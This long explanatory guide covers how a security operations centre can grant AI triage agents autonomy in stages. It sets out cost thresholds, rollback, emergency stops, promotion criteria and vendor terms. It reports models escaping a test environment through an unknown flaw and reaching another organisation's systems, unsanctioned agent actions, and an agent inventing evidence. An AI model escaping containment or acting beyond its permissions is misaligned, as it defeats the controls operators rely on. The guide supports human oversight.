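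Mandiant's 22-second figure for hand-offs between criminal groups is a poor guide to how fast a SOC must act, because it measures how criminals divide their work rather than how soon they do damage. Kutscher reports that the median time between one group's break-in and its hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of the 2025 investigations. They are quick because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in.

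Mandiant reported a median dwell time, the period an intruder is present before anyone detects them, of 14 days, up from 11. For espionage it was 122 days. Waiting ten minutes for approval adds about 0.05% to 14 days. In a typical Mandiant case, the delay came from failing to notice the intruder, and automatic containment can't help until the right alert appears. It may even do harm in an espionage case, because a spy with access to five machines can realize they have been detected when one is isolated.

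The 29-minute average is more relevant, although it covers only criminal groups and comes from CrowdStrike, which sells automated containment. It supports acting at once when a tool has recognised a fast attack early, such as when a laptop has begun to encrypt its files, but it offers little support for doing so after an unusual sign-in that may come from an employee at a conference.

### Narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible

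Under the Australian Signals Directorate's rule, autonomous actions must be "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". Each condition excludes something that a SOC might otherwise allow.

A narrow scope specifies the action, the machines, the trigger and the maximum number of actions in a given period. For example, "isolate an ordinary employee's laptop when the EDR tool detects mass file encryption, at most five an hour" lets staff predict what the agent will do, while "contain threats on laptops" is too broad. The scope should also include the explicit "do-not-do" rules that ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend, such as a rule against acting on login servers or the payroll system.

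Preapproval means a named person has accepted the action for those conditions in advance, along with the mistakes it will sometimes cause. The agent can't extend this approval to cases it considers similar. For example, if it detects mass file deletion instead of mass encryption, it has to ask for approval.

An action is reversible only if staff can undo it in practice. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts that AI may trigger recovery steps, but wants a human to approve destructive or irreversible ones, such as restoring a system or rolling back data. Undoing a mistake this way can be riskier than the mistake itself. For example, restoring Monday's backup on Thursday erases three days of legitimate work along with the intruder's changes.

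The Australian Signals Directorate also sees a use for running several response playbooks at once "at machine speed" during a surge of incidents, while people continue to make the high-impact decisions. For uncertain cases, it suggests that the AI propose containment and a person review the proposal. A SOC still has to set the confidence level at which an agent should take a permitted action.

### When acting without approval pays

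Suppose an alert has a probability p of being a real attack. If the agent acts at once and the alert is harmless, the SOC pays B, the cost of a wrong action. If it waits for approval and the attack is real, the SOC pays D, the damage that acting at once would have averted. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × B and waiting costs p × D, so acting is cheaper when

p × D > (1 − p) × B

which gives

p > B ÷ (B + D)

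D is smaller than the cost of the whole attack. If a person would reach the alert in 25 minutes anyway, D covers only what the intruder could do because of those 25 minutes. The table sets D at $50,000 throughout, and all the costs are invented.

| Action | Cost of a wrong action (B) | Acting pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate an employee's laptop | $500 | 1.0% |
| Disable an ordinary account | $1,000 | 2.0% |
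| Isolate a shared file server | $50,000 | 50% |
| Isolate the central login server | $2 million | 97.6% |

The agent can be wrong 98 times out of 100 about isolating the laptop and still save money. To save money by isolating the central login server, it must be right about 98% of the time, because that server checks everyone's password and most of the company can't work without it.

In the invented SOC, one alert in 500 (0.2%) is attack-related. That is well below the 1% break-even point, so isolating a laptop for every alert would lose money. About 14% of the alerts that AIDA would escalate are attack-related, and isolation would pay on all of them if D were the same for every kind of alert, but it isn't. Nearly all the attacks in ALERT-BENCH were web scans, and isolating an employee's laptop does nothing to stop someone scanning the company's website. D is zero for those alerts, so isolation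 isn't justified however likely an attack is. The SOC therefore has to estimate D separately for each type of alert.

D should also be higher for the login server than for a laptop, because an intruder who controls that server can create accounts across the company. If 25 minutes of that access would do $2 million of damage, the threshold falls to 50%, and at $20 million it falls to 9%. This is a serious argument for automating even the most disruptive action, because acting and waiting can both be most expensive in the same cases.

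p is hard to estimate. To be 95% confident that an agent is right more than 97.6% of the time, a SOC would need to see about 120 correct decisions in a row. No SOC will have had 120 attacks on its login server. But a SOC may learn within weeks that more than 1% of its file-encryption alerts are real, which is enough for laptops. The agent's own confidence score of 98% is no substitute, because nobody has checked it against 120 outcomes either. A smaller action is often better. If the agent ends one suspicious administrator session and leaves the server running, B might fall from $2 million to a few thousand dollars.

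The formula also counts the cost of each mistake separately. The $500 for a laptop assumes that the help desk can reconnect it within an hour or so. If one fault isolates 1,000 laptops in a morning, the help desk can't keep up, and the loss will exceed 1,000 × $500. An hourly cap would limit the loss by making the agent ask a person about the next batch after five isolations. In a real outbreak the cap would delay containment a little, but five isolations in an hour is so unusual for a SOC with 20 attack-related alerts a day that somebody should be looking anyway.

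### What "reversible" covers

The SOC needs to know how long a containment action takes to undo, what resources that requires and what effects remain afterwards. A vendor may call an action reversible because the product has an undo button.

| Action | How staff undo it | Time, once someone notices | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating a laptop | Reconnect it from the EDR console | Minutes | Lost working time |
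| Disabling an account | Enable it again | Minutes | Missed messages; scheduled jobs that failed |
| Blocking a network address | Remove the block | Minutes | Orders that never arrived |
| Deleting a file | Restore a backup, if there is one | Hours | Loss of changes since the backup |
| Closing an alert | Reopen the ticket | Seconds | Whatever an intruder did meanwhile |

The times are approximate, and they start only when somebody notices the problem. An employee whose computer the agent has isolated will notice at once if she is at her desk, but a customer whose address it has blocked may buy elsewhere without reporting the block.

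How long it takes to undo a laptop's isolation depends on who has to do the work. An analyst can reconnect the laptop from a console in a minute, but only if isolation has left its connection to that console open. Otherwise a technician needs physical access to the laptop, which could take days if the employee is at a conference abroad.

An automatic time limit can help with containment actions that nobody would notice. For example, a block on a network address might end after an hour unless a person extends it. The same limit on isolated laptops would also reconnect any that an intruder still controls, so for laptops the timer should alert someone to check the machine before it is reconnected.

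### A faulty update that took days to undo

The best-documented case of security software doing widespread damage on its own is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which did not involve AI. CrowdStrike sent a file of detection content to its Falcon software on Windows machines. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) explains that the software expected 20 input fields but the update supplied 21. The mismatch made the software read memory outside its permitted area, which crashed Windows.

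TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate that the update hit about 8.5 million Windows devices, under 1% of the total but including machines at hospitals and airlines. Many of the affected devices crashed again each time they restarted.

CrowdStrike issued a corrected file after 78 minutes. But a machine that crashes while starting can't download anything, so staff around the world had to start machines in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Where the disk was encrypted, they also needed a separate recovery key for each machine. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online on 24 July, five days after the update, and about 99% on 29 July. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% was close to normal. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so the share of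 crashed machines still offline on 24 July must have been higher than the overall share.

The fix was ready in just over an hour, but recovery took days because the fault had cut off the route for delivering it. An agent that isolates machines can cause the same problem if it isolates the server that sends the release command.

In April 2025, Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra ID, locked people out of their accounts because their credentials had supposedly leaked. This case is closer to wrong containment, though the figures are less complete. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) reports that many users in various organisations lost access, including some who don't sign in with passwords.

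Microsoft found that it was wrongly storing some users' sign-in tokens in its logs. Cyber Security News' *Microsoft addresses Entra ID token logging issue alerts to protect users* reports that the company cancelled those tokens as a precaution, which set off false alerts about leaked credentials between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on 20 April.

That may not be the whole explanation, because Microsoft introduced a tool called MACE Credential Revocation the same weekend, and many administrators blamed it. Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) traces one blocked account through its audit log. The tool appeared in the organisation's systems at 05:00 UTC on Saturday 19 April and forced the account to sign in again about a minute later. This was a day before the period Microsoft gave. The author could work this out only because the log recorded which component acted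 and when.

### Rolling back an action, a verdict or the agent

After an agent goes wrong, a SOC may need to roll back the agent's actions, its verdicts, and the agent itself. Rolling back an action returns a machine or account to its earlier state, for example by reconnecting a laptop. Rolling back verdicts means reopening alerts the agent closed and judging them again. Rolling back the agent means returning it to an earlier version or withdrawing permissions it has gained.

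Restoring an earlier version of the agent, reconnecting isolated laptops and reopening closed alerts are separate tasks. If the SOC only restores last week's version, future verdicts should improve, but the laptops that the faulty version isolated stay offline and the alerts it closed stay closed. A manager who hears that staff have "rolled back the agent" should also ask about the laptops and the alerts.

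ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping versions of an agent so that operators can return to known good behaviour. Each version has to include the model, instructions, list of searches, connections and settings, because a change to any of them can alter the agent's verdicts. ASD also says organisations should check the restored system's behaviour before letting it act alone again. A vendor that hosts the model may already have withdrawn the old version, so the buyer should settle in the contract how long earlier versions stay available.

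Withdrawing the agent's permission to close tickets or isolate machines is quicker than restoring an earlier version, because the SOC can do it without the vendor's help and before anyone has found the cause. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest withdrawing permissions automatically when an agent behaves unexpectedly, and the adoption plan in the next section sets conditions for this. Once the agent can do no more harm, staff should first reconnect people whose machines were wrongly isolated, because they are waiting, and then review the agent's verdicts, which usually takes the longest.

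### Three days of wrong verdicts

Suppose the invented SOC's agent has AIDA's error rates until Monday morning, when its vendor installs an update. The update uses an outdated name for a field in the mail logs, so every search of those logs returns nothing, and the agent concludes that nothing happened. It now misses 8 of each day's 20 attack-related alerts instead of 0.6. Nobody notices until Thursday morning, when the agent closes the alerts from a planted attack.

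The problem would not have been noticeable in the daily totals, because the agent used to close about 9,863 alerts a day and now closes about 9,871. Over the three days it closes about 29,600 alerts, 24 of them attack-related. Reading all of the closed alerts at ten minutes each would take over 4,900 hours, or 99 days of the SOC's analyst time, while 10,000 new alerts arrived each day.

The team can avoid most of this reading if the SOC has kept a few records with every verdict:

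| Record | What it lets the team find |
|---|---|
| Version of the agent | Alerts that the faulty version judged |
| Each search, its source and the number of results | Closures that relied on an empty mail search |
| Evidence cited for the verdict | Closures that had other support |
| Alert type, account and machine | Closures to check first, such as those about administrators |

Suppose these records show that 2,000 of the 29,600 closures relied on an empty mail search. The team restores the previous version and uses it to recheck those alerts. This costs $220 at AIDA's $0.11 per alert. It takes a little over four hours if each alert takes two and a half minutes and 20 run at a time.

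The old version would have missed about 2 of the 24 attack-related alerts anyway, so the fault hid about 22. The rerun should escalate about 21 of these, plus at most 23 or so harmless alerts. About 44 alerts would then need a first look, which would take a little over seven hours of work instead of 99 days.

If the records are missing, the team can still rerun all 29,600. This would cost about $3,300 and take 62 hours with 20 running at a time. Analysts might then have up to 350 false escalations to read, which would take up to 58 hours. That is manageable, so good records help mainly by cutting the rerun from 62 hours to four while intruders may still be inside.

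When the agent reruns an investigation, each search has to cover the hours around the original alert, because a search of "the last 24 hours" on a later day would cover the wrong period. The logs must also still exist. Kutscher warns that the usual 90 days of storage is too short for the longest intrusions, some of which lasted nearly 400 days.

The team may also have misunderstood the fault. It can check by running the faulty version, with no power to act, on stored alerts from earlier planted attacks. If that version misses any attacks that didn't involve mail, 2,000 is too few. Running the same test before Monday's installation would probably have prevented the episode.

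Reopening an alert doesn't take back the time an intruder has gained. If the agent closed an alert at nine on Monday and the team reopened it at nine on Thursday, the intruder had 72 hours, about 150 times CrowdStrike's average breakout time. The analyst can't just disable the account, as with a fresh sign-in, because the intruder may have other accounts by then. The analyst has to trace everything the account did in those three days and every machine it reached. If each of the 21 recovered alerts took 75 minutes, the average investigation in Prophet Security's survey, they would add 26 hours of work, and these cases will probably take longer than average.

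### Stopping the agent

The SOC needs a quick way to stop further mistakes before it can undo anything. The NCSC published interim advice on this on 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* links the advice to several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC advises that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. This may require more than ending the agent's program. The NCSC also wants controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and cut its connection to the model.

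Even after a SOC ends the agent's program, the EDR console will carry out any isolation commands the agent has already sent. The stop procedure should therefore also cancel waiting commands and revoke the agent's credentials. The NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity, which lets the SOC revoke its access without locking out anyone else.

Any analyst on shift should be able to use the stop control without asking a manager, since an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than arguing about whether to stop. The control must also work after the agent's most damaging actions. If staff have to sign in through the company's login server to reach it, they can't stop an agent that has isolated that server. The emergency accounts that guard against mistakenly locking out administrators also solve this problem.

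When the agent stops, half-finished investigations should go back into the queue as open alerts, which is consistent with the agencies' advice to make systems fail safe. If a time-out counts as "nothing found", stopping the agent would close those alerts. Staff also need a list of everything the agent did in the hours before it stopped, taken from logs that it couldn't change.

The NCSC suggests running experiments in office hours first, when more people can watch, and moving to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. This is sound advice, because an agent that isolates the wrong laptops at night can go on doing so for hours. But the speed of automatic containment matters most at night, when the only analyst is asleep, so a SOC that never uses it outside office hours will see little of the benefit that justified it.

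### Working without the agent

Without the agent, the hypothetical SOC would go back to reading 300 alerts a day and leaving 9,700 unread, so a manager may hesitate to turn off an agent that seems only slightly wrong.

The manager can often remove the agent's permissions to close and contain but let it keep searching and escalating. Even the faulty agent in the example finds 12 of the 20 attack-related alerts each day, while 300 alerts picked at random would include an average of 0.6 of them. The alerts it would have closed stay open, so the team has no verdicts to roll back later. The manager needs to stop the agent completely if it is leaking data or following an attacker's instructions, because its searches and escalations are then harmful too.

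The SOC must also be able to contain attacks by hand. That requires an analyst on call, written steps for isolating a machine without the agent, and phone numbers that people can look up when email is down. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests asking vendors whether staff can roll back or isolate the AI without disrupting core security functions. This may not be possible if the detection rules and ticket queue run inside the same product as the agent.

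A switch-off shift tests only whether analysts can still judge alerts. To test whether staff can undo the agent's actions, the SOC can have it isolate ten spare laptops and a test account, preferably at night. Staff then stop the agent, cancel its waiting commands, release the machines, restore the previous version and reopen a batch of closed alerts. They should time each step from the moment somebody notices the problem.

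The results may change what the agent is allowed to do. The $500 estimate for a wrongly isolated laptop was based on a quick release. If the exercise shows that an employee whose laptop is isolated on a Friday night waits until Monday afternoon to get it back online, and the cost is closer to $5,000, the break-even probability rises from 1% to 9%. The SOC can then restrict automatic isolation to types of alert that are more often real, or pay for a weekend help desk.

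## A staged adoption plan

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend deploying agents in phases that gradually increase their access and autonomy. They also advise organisations to keep evaluating agents and to "roll back autonomy and access in response to failures". They don't define the phases or specify how much evidence each one requires, so a SOC has to decide both.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave similar advice in a notice of 24 July, after a test at OpenAI spread to another organisation's systems. OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, on a benchmark of maximum cyber capability, and had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict cyber activity. To get the benchmark's solution, the models broke out of their test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted. They then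 accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform used by AI researchers.

The directorate still encourages organisations to use agents for cyber defence, but wants them to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and extend autonomy only as confidence grows and safeguards mature. OpenAI had given those models an offensive task, which no SOC gives its triage agent, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a triage agent would overstep. But it shows that models can get past a boundary their operators trusted. In the early stages, a SOC should therefore give the agent an account that can't change anything.

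### Six stages for one class of alert

Suppose 500 of the invented SOC's 10,000 daily alerts are for sign-ins from a new country to ordinary accounts, like the finance employee's. One of the 500 is attack-related, the same rate as in the whole queue. Analysts read about 60 of these alerts a day, which takes 10 of their 50 hours, and nobody reads the other 440.

The tables below take this class of alert through six stages. No agency has published these stages, and every number is illustrative.

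| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to enter | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Retrieval only | Search sign-in, device and travel records when an analyst asks | Staff try to change something through its account and fail | The analyst reads the records behind each answer |
| 2. Replay | Reach verdicts on stored alerts | Four weeks of use without unexplained errors; complete logs for each test alert | Staff compare each verdict with a known answer |
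| 3. Shadow mode | Reach verdicts on live alerts, with no effect | In replay, it closed at most 2 of 124 attack-related alerts | Analysts judge their 60 alerts without seeing its verdicts; staff compare the two |
| 4. Recommended verdicts | Show its verdicts and move suspicious alerts up the queue | Four weeks in shadow mode; it closed at most 1 of 20 newly planted attacks | An analyst approves every closure |
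| 5. Delegated closing | Close alerts of this class alone, citing a record the suspect can't write to | The test results apply to the exact version in use; auditors catch 7 of 10 planted wrong closures | Staff audit 20 closures a day |
| 6. Preapproved containment | Disable an ordinary account when travel records contradict the sign-in, at most five an hour | More than 2% of its escalations are real attacks; staff have undone a test lockout at night within an hour | An analyst checks each lockout as soon as it happens |

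| Stage | Rollback | Owner | Step back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Retrieval only | Revoke its account | SOC manager | It exposes data the analyst shouldn't see, or keeps inventing records |
| 2. Replay | Restore the previous version; nothing live has changed | Lead detection engineer | It misses more attacks than the limit allows |
| 3. Shadow mode | Switch it off; the queue stays as it was | Lead detection engineer | It misses too many planted attacks, or searches before the logs arrive |
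| 4. Recommended verdicts | Hide its verdicts; recheck closures that relied on the fault | Shift lead | Analysts approve more than 3 of 10 planted wrong closures |
| 5. Delegated closing | Withdraw the closing permission; rerun the affected alerts | The manager named for this class | It closes 2 of a month's 10 planted attacks, or anyone changes the agent |
| 6. Preapproved containment | Cancel waiting commands; re-enable accounts; require approval again | Head of security, with the IT manager's agreement | It acts outside its scope, or a wrong lockout takes over an hour to undo |

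In the replay stage, the agent should have to search a working SIEM for its evidence, as in the test by Tsegai and colleagues. Staff must also hide anything written after the alert, such as the analyst's closing note, or the agent can look up the answer.

Past alerts alone won't provide enough attacks. Analysts read 12% of the alerts in this class. If they choose at random and recognise every attack, they find about 11 attack-related alerts in 90 days, which is as far back as many SOCs keep their logs. The other 113 that the replay needs have to come from planted attacks. Alerts that nobody read can't be used as harmless examples, since some of them were probably attacks.

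Shadow mode, in which the agent judges live alerts but its verdicts have no effect, can reveal timing problems that don't appear in replay. In an interview with PCQuest, Aaron Bugal of the security vendor Sophos suggests collecting logs from critical systems in near real time instead of waiting 15 minutes to send them to the SIEM. If logs arrive 15 minutes late, an agent that finishes in two and a half minutes will find nothing in them. The same agent passes in a replay because the logs are already complete.

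The SOC gets most of the improvement in detection at stage 4, which doesn't require letting the agent close alerts. At AIDA's error rates, the agent would escalate about 7 of the 500 daily alerts, including nearly all the attacks, and analysts could read the escalated alerts in 70 minutes.

Delegated closing mainly saves time. Analysts would read 7 escalations and 20 audited closures instead of 60 alerts, which frees 5.5 hours a day, enough to review 33 alerts of other kinds. The saving disappears if another 33 sign-ins a day lack an independent travel record and a person has to review them. A SOC in that position can reasonably stay at stage 4.

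### Setting the thresholds

The limit of 2 misses in 124 is based on the costs used earlier. If a missed attack costs $100,000 and a review costs $10, the miss rate needs to be below about 5%. Two misses in 124 varied attacks would give 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, as would one miss in 93 or none in 59.

An agent with AIDA's miss rate of 3.1% is good enough, but it would pass this test only about one time in four. The SOC could plant more attacks, which would give a good agent a better chance of passing, or it could re-examine its cost estimates. If other alerts would catch half of the intrusions the agent misses, a miss costs half as much and the limit rises to about 10%. The SOC could then accept two misses in 61 attacks, and an agent like AIDA would pass about seven times in ten. The SOC should decide whether to make either change before it sees the results.

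A SOC can put its own figures into the same calculation. The hardest figure to estimate is the share of alerts that are attack-related. If a SOC finds eleven attacks in 90 days, the true rate could easily be half the observed rate or nearly twice it.

The threshold for stepping back needs the same care. If missing one of the ten attacks planted each month were enough to withdraw the closing permission, an agent like AIDA would lose it in 27% of months, and staff would soon start making exceptions. If it took two misses in a month, such an agent would lose the permission in about 4% of months, while one that misses 40% of attacks would still lose it in 95% of months.

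### Two organisations that started with analysts in charge

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* documents a 14-month project in the SOC of a large university. Two researchers worked there as tier-1 analysts and built an agent, the Companion, that could search records and draft reports but couldn't change anything. They used it on their own tickets first. For the last four months they offered it to colleagues with at least six months' experience, who remained responsible for every verdict.

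Analysts used the system on only three tickets in the first four weeks. They wanted proof that its search results were real, so the researchers added screenshots of the pages it had looked up. In the last four weeks, analysts used it on 48% of tickets. The three main users estimated that it saved them roughly 30% to 50% of their time, though the study did not measure how long tickets took without it.

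The study compared the Companion's drafts with what analysts filed on 108 tickets. Analysts kept at least some of its text on 91% of them but agreed with its verdict on only 67%. Much of the disagreement arose because the Companion was too cautious. Of the 40 alerts it marked uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless, including 15 from one rule about a tunnelling service that students often use. The Companion could not look up how common the service's use was on campus.

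Analysts appear to have agreed with all 38 of the Companion's "benign" verdicts, the kind that matters most for delegated closing. But they chose which tickets to give it and read its reasoning first, and nobody independently rechecked the verdicts, so the study has no miss rate. In one case the Companion named a suspicious domain that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. An analyst discovered this by asking where the domain came from, which nobody would have done under delegated closing.

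The researchers built the tool they evaluated, and they acknowledge that this may have introduced bias. Their funding came from the US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research, not from a vendor.

Elastic, which sells a SIEM, tests its agents in its internal SOC. It reports that the agents' verdicts at first matched analysts' reasons for closing cases about 60% of the time, and that analysts stopped reading the agents' summaries. Elastic then gave the agents staff records, the investigation guide for each detection rule, and analysts' reasons for closing similar cases in the past 30 days. Agreement rose to 92% with the same model.

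This result is useful, but like CrowdStrike's 98%, it measures agreement with analysts, not missed attacks. Elastic's analysts also see the agent's verdict before they decide, and they can now agree with one click on an "AI Correct" button that fills in the closure notes.

Musquez, a security automation engineer at the company, has also written about its decision to let AI close 12% of cases on its own, and breaks down accuracy at each confidence level. Checking accuracy this way is sensible before letting AI close cases. But if accuracy again means agreement with analysts, the SOC still needs to plant attacks to measure the miss rate.

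Elastic has a commercial interest in all these results, since its Elastic Security 9.6 includes a set of agents called AlertZero, as Pogorelec reports in *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog* (2026). But its advice to customers is fairly cautious. It suggests starting with notes and tags and comparing them with analysts' decisions. The product does not close alerts automatically until the customer turns this on for chosen rules and sets a confidence threshold.

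### Why each class needs its own promotion

Suppose an agent catches all of 80 planted web scans but only 14 of 20 planted attacks on administrator accounts. Its overall score is 94%, but it misses 30% of the attacks that would do the most damage. If a SOC promoted the agent for all alert types based on its overall score, the agent could close alerts about administrator accounts, where its error rate is highest.

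Chen and colleagues used a strict form of promotion by class in REFINE, which let the agent automatically close more alerts of each type only while it still escalated every past threat. For one type, related to a Windows sign-in protocol, this raised accuracy on past alerts from 22% to 91% without a missed threat. But REFINE later missed threats, which showed that a perfect score on past alerts isn't enough for promotion. The SOC also needs to test the agent on attacks not used to tune it.

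Testing by class is slow. If a team needs a day or two to plant ten attacks, planting 113 takes between two and five working weeks. The invented SOC can't do that for every detection rule, so it should start with classes that take up many analyst-hours. Some classes don't need an agent. In its own SOC, Elastic uses fixed database queries to close obvious false positives and sends the rest to agents that specialise in areas such as laptops, cloud systems and online software.

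### Changes that reopen the decision

The evidence for a promotion applies to one version of the agent, including its model, instructions and data sources. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend evaluating agents under changes in models, tools and access to resources. A SOC should also evaluate them under changes in instructions. In Elastic's SOC, the added context raised agreement by 32 points, so losing a source of that context could probably do considerable harm.

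Some changes to the agent are easy to miss. In a set-up like Elastic's, an engineer who edits a rule's investigation guide also changes the agent's instructions for that rule. The record of past closures also changes every day without anyone editing it, and the agent's instructions tell it to treat analysts' closure reasons as the truth. Once the agent closes alerts itself, the SOC has to keep those closures out of the record, or a wrong closure will become evidence for more wrong closures.

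At the university, analysts could write their own instructions for the Companion, and did so for 55 of the 108 tickets. This made the drafts more useful to them and did little harm while a person decided each case. The SOC would have to settle on one set of instructions before letting the Companion close tickets on its own, because otherwise nobody could tell which version had passed the tests.

Reopening the decision needn't take months. At AIDA's rates and speed, replaying 124 stored attack alerts, 20 at a time, costs about $14 and takes under 20 minutes. The agent's permission to close alerts stays suspended until the new version passes. After a change of model or data source, the SOC should add a week or so in shadow mode. The SOC should also replace some of the stored attacks regularly, or engineers will gradually adjust the agent to pass that set.

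### Why a quiet quarter proves little

Three months without a reported problem is weak evidence that an agent can safely close sign-in alerts. The invented SOC would receive about 90 attack-related sign-in alerts in that time, and an agent that misses 40% of them would wrongly close 36. If each missed intrusion has a 1 in 50 chance of coming to light within the quarter, there is a 48% chance that nobody notices any of them.

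With an agent like AIDA, the chance of a quiet quarter is about 95%, only twice the chance with the bad agent. An agent like AIDA is about 120 times as likely as the bad one to catch ten planted attacks in a row, and the SOC can run that test in a day or two.

A perfect test score can be equally weak evidence. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect precision and recall for a triage agent on six artificial alerts. Four of the six must have been attacks, given the simpler program's recall in the same test. An agent that misses half of all attacks would catch all four about one time in 16.

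### Whether staging is too slow

On this schedule, the hypothetical SOC would need about three months to reach recommended verdicts for one class of alert. Criminal groups take 29 minutes on average to move from one system to another, so a manager could reasonably object that the SOC is testing software while attackers get through.

Analysts don't see the agent's verdicts in shadow mode, so they can miss attacks that it flags. Over four weeks, about 28 attack-related sign-ins arrive, and about 25 of them go unread. An agent like AIDA would flag 24 of those. The SOC can avoid most of this loss by having someone read the agent's escalations at the end of each day, after analysts have recorded their own verdicts. This departs slightly from pure shadow mode, but it takes only 70 minutes and doesn't spoil the comparison. It is also safe, because it can only increase the attention an alert gets.

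The argument about speed is strongest for containment, and not every alert class has to go through all six stages. Letting an agent close the alert has no benefit when a laptop starts encrypting its files, so that class can go from replay and a short period in shadow mode straight to preapproved isolation. A fixed rule in the EDR tool may be enough, without a language model, and the SOC could test and enable it while the sign-in agent is still in replay.

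Faster attackers are a reason to be more cautious about closing alerts. Closing an alert early doesn't stop an attack, and closing one wrongly gives a fast intruder more time.

### Making it possible to step back

A more cynical objection is that companies only ever move up the stages, never back down. The manager who bought the agent wants to report progress, and the company soon finds other uses for the hours the agent saves. Analysts may also resist losing it. One said "I don't work tickets without the Companion" near the end of the university study.

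The objection is probably right about what happens by default. One remedy is to make each permission expire, so that keeping it requires a decision. The invented SOC could let the agent's permission to close sign-in alerts lapse after 90 days unless the named manager renews it with current test results. ASD's ACSC and its partners already recommend expiry times for authority that agents delegate.

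Stepping back should also be easy. If the SOC withdraws only the closing permission for sign-ins, the agent can still recommend verdicts and escalate attacks, and its work on other classes continues. But analysts will again need the 5.5 hours a day that delegated closing had freed. If the company has cut those hours from the budget, the SOC can't return to stage 4, even if its policy requires it. The manager should therefore reserve that time for work that can wait, such as hunting for threats or improving detection rules, until the agent has kept its permission through several renewals.

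### Buying the agent as a service

A small SOC that buys triage as a service may have AI closing its cases from the first day. Bugal told PCQuest that autonomous functions review, resolve and close more than half the cases in Sophos's managed service, which has over 60,000 customers. He described several layers of checks, with senior analysts reviewing uncertain cases. The interview includes no error rate, and Sophos has a commercial interest in the service. Bugal also stressed reviewing autonomous decisions during the first 90 to 180 days, and a buyer can ask for this in the contract.

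The Australian Signals Directorate warns that vendors' claims and demonstrations aren't enough to show that a tool will perform well in a real environment. It publishes two lists of questions for vendors. The table turns some of these questions into contract terms and tests that a small team can manage.

| Question for the vendor | Contract term | The SOC's own test |
|---|---|---|
| What evidence from real operations supports your results? | Yearly figures for attack-related alerts tested and closed, by kind of attack | Plant ten attacks without warning the vendor's analysts |
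| What happens when a data source fails? | Affected alerts stay open, and the vendor notifies the customer | Stop one log feed for an hour |
| How can we restrict or disable the AI? | Closing starts switched off, with a separate setting for each alert class | Use the switch on a Sunday night |
| Which outside models do you depend on? | Notice before any change of model or instructions | Repeat the planted attacks after each notice |
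| Can you reconstruct a decision afterwards? | An exportable record of every search, result and version | Request the full record of five closures |
| Who is accountable for errors? | A named contact and a deadline for reporting wrong closures | Report a planted miss and time the response |
| What data do you keep or reuse, and where? | No training on the customer's data without consent; a list of countries | Hard to test; ask for an independent audit |

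A small customer's test is meant to find local faults. The vendor can measure its agent across thousands of customers, but it may not know that one customer's mail logs never arrive. Planting ten attacks and cutting off a log feed for an hour has a good chance of revealing such faults. Ten attacks are too few to measure the miss rate precisely. Even if the service catches all of them, the SOC can conclude only that the rate is probably below 26%.

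A small buyer may not be able to negotiate all these terms. The separate settings for closing and the exportable record matter most, because without them the SOC can neither limit the agent's verdicts nor recheck them. If the vendor refuses both but lets the SOC switch off closing entirely, the SOC can still use the service for searches and recommended verdicts. If the vendor won't allow that either, the SOC should look for another vendor.
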